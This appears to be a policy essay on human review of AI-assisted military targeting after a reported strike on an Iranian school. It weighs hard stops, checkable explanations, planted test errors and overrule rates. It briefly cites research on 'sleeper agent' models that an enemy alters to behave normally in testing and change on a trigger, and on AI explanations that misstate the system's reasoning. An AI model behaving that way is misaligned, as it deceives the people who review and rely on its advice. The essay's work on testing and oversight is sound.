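Commanders in the Iran campaign reportedly bypassed warnings about old intelligence. A warning lets a strike go ahead if a busy staff does nothing further. A hard stop would have kept the target out of the approval queue until someone compared the record with a recent image.

A hard stop also limits the pace of attack to the pace of checking. Defense One (2026) argues that before the Minab strike, the military acquired targets faster than it could verify them with the imagery agency's data. If a fifth of 1,000 targets had expired records and each took an hour to check, about 17 analysts could check them in one twelve-hour shift. That is extra work, but not much for a campaign that staff have spent months preparing.

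The expiry date is hard to choose because a bunker in the desert may stay the same for 20 years, while a building on the edge of a base can change hands within a year. A single limit for every target would waste analysts' time on bunkers and encourage commanders to demand a way around it. Commanders would need an exception for emergencies anyway, but requiring a named officer to give a reason for each one would at least let a superior see when exceptions had become routine.

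*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) proposes requiring the Pentagon to pause after grave civilian harm, allow an independent audit and account publicly for what happened. Hudson also writes that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran, so pausing the whole system would have halted or slowed most of the campaign. A narrower rule could suspend strikes only on targets that share the suspected fault, such as all buildings targeted using records that one agency had not updated.

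### Explanations

Requiring the software to explain its recommendations could help a reviewer notice when one depends on a weak clue, but an explanation can also make a wrong recommendation more convincing. Probasco and colleagues cite research in which explanations that did not reflect the system's actual reasoning made people more likely to accept its mistakes. Language models are a particular concern because their fabricated reasons tend to fit what the user already expects.

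Other experiments also provide little evidence that more explanation improves judgment. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), changing how detailed the AI's advice was and whether it came with a plain-language explanation affected how often people followed it, but not how well they told correct advice from flawed advice. In *Engaging with AI*, visual explanations improved reliance only slightly. Questions that prompted reflection made participants examine the advice more critically, but they still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong.

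Letting people question an AI over several turns may work better than giving them a fixed explanation to read. *Annie, Are You Okay?* cites evidence that such conversation sometimes leads people to rely on the AI more appropriately. It also cites studies in which conversation led people to rely too much on an AI that was wrong.

The most useful explanation for a reviewer is probably one she can check. If she reads "This building is a depot because trucks arrive at night," she may simply agree, but if the explanation links to the three dated images of trucks, she can see that all three show the same night. Following the links takes longer than reading a paragraph, so a headquarters that buys a system with explanations but doesn't allow time to test them may make its reviewers more confident without making them better at finding errors.

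### Independent checks and Central Command's changes

A second reviewer helps most if she has information that the first reviewer and the software lacked. A commentary on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, points out that journalists identified the Minab school as civilian from open sources alone. US forces once had more checks of this kind. Human Rights Watch lists multiple intelligence sources and teams that advised on the civilian environment among the improvements of recent years. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's civilian-harm programme, launched in 2022, called for real-time maps of where civilians were. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Current and former officials, some of whom may have worked on the programme, told Allam that it would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians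 harmed over the following year.

Part of Central Command's response to the strike has been to use more AI. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting from September 2026, describes dozens of modifications to Maven by the command, Palantir and the Pentagon office that runs the programme. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts determine whether a building is military or civilian. The command also added more open-source intelligence and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

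These changes address the right problem. If the software compares old and new images for every planned target, nobody has to suspect a record is wrong before it gets checked. But neither the command nor Palantir has published results, so it is not known how many bad records the new checks find or how many false alarms they raise.

The independence of a second AI check depends mostly on what data it uses. Two models from different companies will probably make the same mistake if both read the same outdated entry, but even a single model can catch its own earlier error when given a new photograph.

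| Second check | New information | Likely result for an outdated record like Minab's | What could still fool it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another AI model reads the same record | None | Repeats the error | Any error in the record |
| A second person reads the same target folder | Only what she already knows | Probably repeats the error | Any convincing error in the folder |
| Software compares old and recent satellite images | A recent image | Should flag the fence and new entrances | A building whose use changed only indoors |
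| Software searches public maps and websites | Public data | Should find the school's website | Missing or deliberately false entries |
| A civilian-harm specialist researches the site | Several separate sources | Probably finds the school | Lack of time |

The Decoder reports a proposal to compare targets automatically with services such as Google Maps and prompt a person to investigate any match with a site such as a school. A person should investigate each match because, if the system removed matched targets automatically, an enemy could protect any site, including a missile depot, by labeling it a school on an online map.

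Several AI checks can also look like more evidence than they are. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) treats pressure to conform as a drawback that researchers must weigh against accuracy when people receive advice from several AIs. A reviewer who sees three green ticks may not realise that all three came from one database entry. If the screen grouped the checks by source, she would see one tick instead of three.

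Central Command's software also cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. This restriction is sensible because a program that could rewrite those records could also spread its own mistakes through them. But a flag raised in Maven may not help another headquarters that reads the same entry next month. Someone has to send the flag to the agency that owns the record and make sure it responds, or the problem with the analyst's 2019 note will recur despite the better software. The Opinio Juris post *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) makes the broader point that AI can amplify and institutionalise existing failures.

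### Planting known errors

Even with these measures in place, a commander would not know whether reviewers catch mistakes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, so measuring either requires cases where the correct answer is known. A headquarters could create such cases by planting errors in the AI's advice. Airports already do something similar by inserting images of fictitious weapons into the X-rays that baggage screeners see.

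A targeting cell could test its reviewers by having other staff prepare realistic folders with a known fault, such as an old image or a hospital listed as a barracks, along with folders they had carefully verified. Reviewers would know that tests occur but not which folders are tests. The faulty folders would measure how many errors reviewers catch, and the verified ones would measure how many good targets they reject. Regular tests might also keep reviewers alert when the software is nearly always right.

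A small test gives only a rough estimate of how often reviewers catch errors. If they catch six of ten planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 85 percent. If they catch 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50 to 70 percent. At five minutes each, 100 test folders take reviewers a little over eight hours, and writing the folders takes much longer.

Someone could attack a planted target. Running the tests in exercises or on a copy of the system with no connection to firing units is safer, but people may then behave more carefully than they do at work. The tests also measure only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn of "sleeper agents", models that an enemy has altered to behave normally in testing and change when a particular trigger appears. Reviewers might miss such a change even if they catch every outdated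 photograph.

Exercises should test commanders as well as analysts. CSET's *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage* recommends involving senior decision-makers in testing the systems they will rely on. A general who has approved a strike on a hospital planted among the targets in an exercise would have good reason to ask for more than a summary next time.

### What overrule rates reveal

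Recording each overrule is much cheaper than planting errors, since choosing a reason from a menu takes seconds. The resulting rate is easy to misread, however. Let $r$ be the share of recommendations that reviewers overrule. With $q$, $c$ and $f$ again standing for the share of recommendations that are wrong, the share of wrong ones that reviewers catch, and the share of right ones that they reject,

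$$r = qc + (1-q)f.$$

A headquarters that knows only $r$ cannot work out the other three. Suppose two headquarters each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and each overrules 100:

| | Headquarters A | Headquarters B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overruled | 64 | 10 |
| Right recommendations overruled | 36 | 90 |
| Overrule rate | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong recommendations approved | 36 | 90 |

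Reviewers in headquarters B do no better than if they had picked which recommendations to reject at random, but their overrule rate looks just as good. Setting a target for the rate would make this worse, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting any recommendations, sound or not.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants overruled the AI in 30.5 percent of trials. They rejected correct advice in 20.8 percent of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7 percent, so only about a third of their overrules caught an error. That is better than rejecting advice at random if less than a third of the advice was wrong. Overruling with this accuracy could still be worthwhile in targeting if a mistaken strike is much worse than a missed target. The overrule rate alone would not have shown that most overrules rejected correct advice.

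Planted errors make the rate more informative. They provide estimates of $c$ and $f$, which give the software's error rate on real recommendations:

$$q = \frac{r-f}{c-f}.$$

For headquarters A, that is (10 − 4) / (64 − 4), or 10 percent. The formula fails for headquarters B because its reviewers reject right and wrong recommendations equally often, so their decisions contain no information about quality. The estimate also depends on the planted errors being about as hard to spot as real ones.

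Even without planted errors, changes in the overrule rate are worth investigating. A sudden fall after a software update might mean the software improved or its new interface is more persuasive. If the night shift overrules half as often as the day shift on similar targets, fatigue is a possible cause. The recorded reasons for overruling may be more useful than the rate. For example, forty overrules marked "record out of date" would point to a database that needs correcting.

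Requiring reasons only for refusals makes approval the easier choice, so reviewers should also have to explain a random sample of their approvals in a sentence each. A log of what a reviewer opened, and for how long, would show whether she had a chance to find an error in the AI's advice, though a long time on screen does not prove that she was reading.

### How many recommendations one person can review

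A headquarters could cap the number of proposals per reviewer or set a minimum review time for each type of target. Probasco and colleagues argue that the speed and number of decisions should depend on the quality of the decision process and on the risk. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes a commander who must answer for AI-derived targets on "a clock that closes in ninety seconds". It adds that Australia's defence AI policy of March 2026 contains principles but no operational standard.

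If the standard were ten minutes per target, someone who spends ten hours of a shift reviewing could handle 60 targets, so 1,000 new targets a day would require 17 reviewers. If four people had to look at each target for ten minutes, the headquarters would need 67. A large command could manage either number, but the added reviewers would cancel much of the staff reduction expected from a 20-person targeting cell.

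Setting a time for review helps only if the reviewer has something useful to do in it. Ten minutes spent reviewing the same faulty folder would not have saved the school. Greipl, writing for the Lieber Institute, thinks that time limits and other restrictions that force people to engage critically may help but are unlikely to be enough.

### Training and protection for refusals

The contrast between Patriot and Aegis is good evidence that training can change how people use very similar machines. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, note that an Aegis engagement involves several qualified sailors, and that a 1991 Navy manual warned them that the friend-or-foe equipment might be malfunctioning. Critics of the Army's Patriot training said it relied on "rote drills". But the Vincennes crew belonged to the Navy, the more sceptical service, and still misread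 a correct display, so training people to distrust the machine is not enough. Reviewers need to practise on cases where the software is wrong and cases where their own judgement is wrong.

Operators also need retraining when the software changes. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe how Tesla sent a safety update to two million cars in December 2023 without training drivers, who could ignore the written notes that came with it. The same problem arises when a targeting system's models change overnight.

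Harper reported that more than 100,000 personnel use Maven. Training each of them for one day would take 800,000 hours, or about 400 working years. Most of them don't approve attacks, so the military could give everyone a short course and reserve demanding examinations for those who do. Short courses are also risky, because people who know a little about AI may trust it more than people who know nothing.

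A well-trained reviewer may still approve a doubtful target if refusing could damage her career. One way to protect her is to send her refusal to a second reviewer with her name removed, and to judge her on whether she had reasonable grounds at the time, even if the target turned out to be real. Supervisors could still look for patterns, such as a reviewer who refuses everything to avoid responsibility. This approach would require a second review and lose some targets. The argument for it rests on reviewers' incentives, as there is little direct evidence of how well it would work in targeting.

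### Recommendations from two research groups

Rosen and Anderson-Samways make four recommendations, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They recommend extending Directive 3000.09 to decision-support systems and requiring a named person accountable for each engagement, careful human review of every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting cycle, legible records of the AI's reasoning, and a legal review. They also recommend funding research on reliability and security, including realistic simulated "military ranges" that put systems under time pressure. They say the Pentagon should buy only systems that resist manipulation and reliably follow their users' intent, and should train operators, commanders and technical staff to recognise failures.

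Review at every stage would require the most resources of these proposals. Unless each stage brings new information, it could also mean that several people sign off on the same material. Naming one accountable person makes it easier to find out who decided, but that person could take the blame for a system that others designed badly.

CSET, the Georgetown research centre, directs its advice more at commanders. Its 2025 recommendations are to:

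- set the time, place and circumstances in which a unit may use the system, and adjust them as risks change
- train operators, with formal examinations for those involved in lethal operations
- certify units repeatedly, and share performance data with specialists
- appoint a responsible AI officer in each unit
- document system flaws and user mistakes, much as the services already report accidents.

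A commander could start on most of this list without waiting for new software. A worried reviewer might also be able to take concerns to the AI officer, though an officer under the same commander may find it hard to slow a campaign down. Neither group's list includes planted errors, but they would fit naturally into CSET's repeated certification.

ARI thinks commanders become involved too late, because the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. It wants certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. Central Command's dozens of changes to Maven suggest that a system in service can be changed more than ARI thinks, but Central Command made them only after the strike on the school.

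### When slower review costs lives

Delay can also kill people, such as a pilot who learns about a missile battery half an hour late. US Air Force Lt. Col. Patricia Brennan writes in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* that the head of Air Force Special Operations Command credited AI with cutting the time to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. Slow analysis also leaves warnings unread. Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his forces were often "leaving a lot of information on the floor" because they had too few analysts. Probasco and colleagues cite Colin Powell's rule that a commander who waits for more than 70 percent of the information will probably decide too late.

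These are strong arguments for fast warnings, but they apply less to strikes on buildings. A false warning sends a pilot on a detour, but a strike on a wrongly identified target can kill a family. An armed force can therefore send warnings automatically and still require a new photograph before a planned strike. The Minab school had been in the database for years, and an hour's delay would have made almost no difference to the campaign.

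Delaying a strike for review carries its own risk when the target may soon move or fire. Suppose a rocket launcher seems to be hidden in a building, and a ten-minute check would reduce the chance of hitting the wrong building from 10 to 4 percent. If a wrong strike would kill 30 people, the check prevents an average of 1.8 deaths. If there is a 20 percent chance that the launcher fires during those ten minutes and kills ten people, the delay causes an average of two deaths, so checking is slightly worse than striking at once. If a wrong strike would kill 50 people, the check prevents an average of three deaths and is worth the delay. Nobody will know these numbers precisely in combat, and the comparison doesn't determine whether a strike is lawful, but it shows why one review time cannot suit every target.

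Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, accepts that Western armed forces cannot keep their present form of oversight at machine speed. He wants them to redesign it, and wants allied governments to agree in advance which judgments must stay human. Under British doctrine, a legal adviser already considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser separately considers whether they should. Faster software can gather evidence for both questions, and a headquarters can use some of the hours saved to review the targets most likely to be wrong, if its commanders do not use all that time to approve more strikes.
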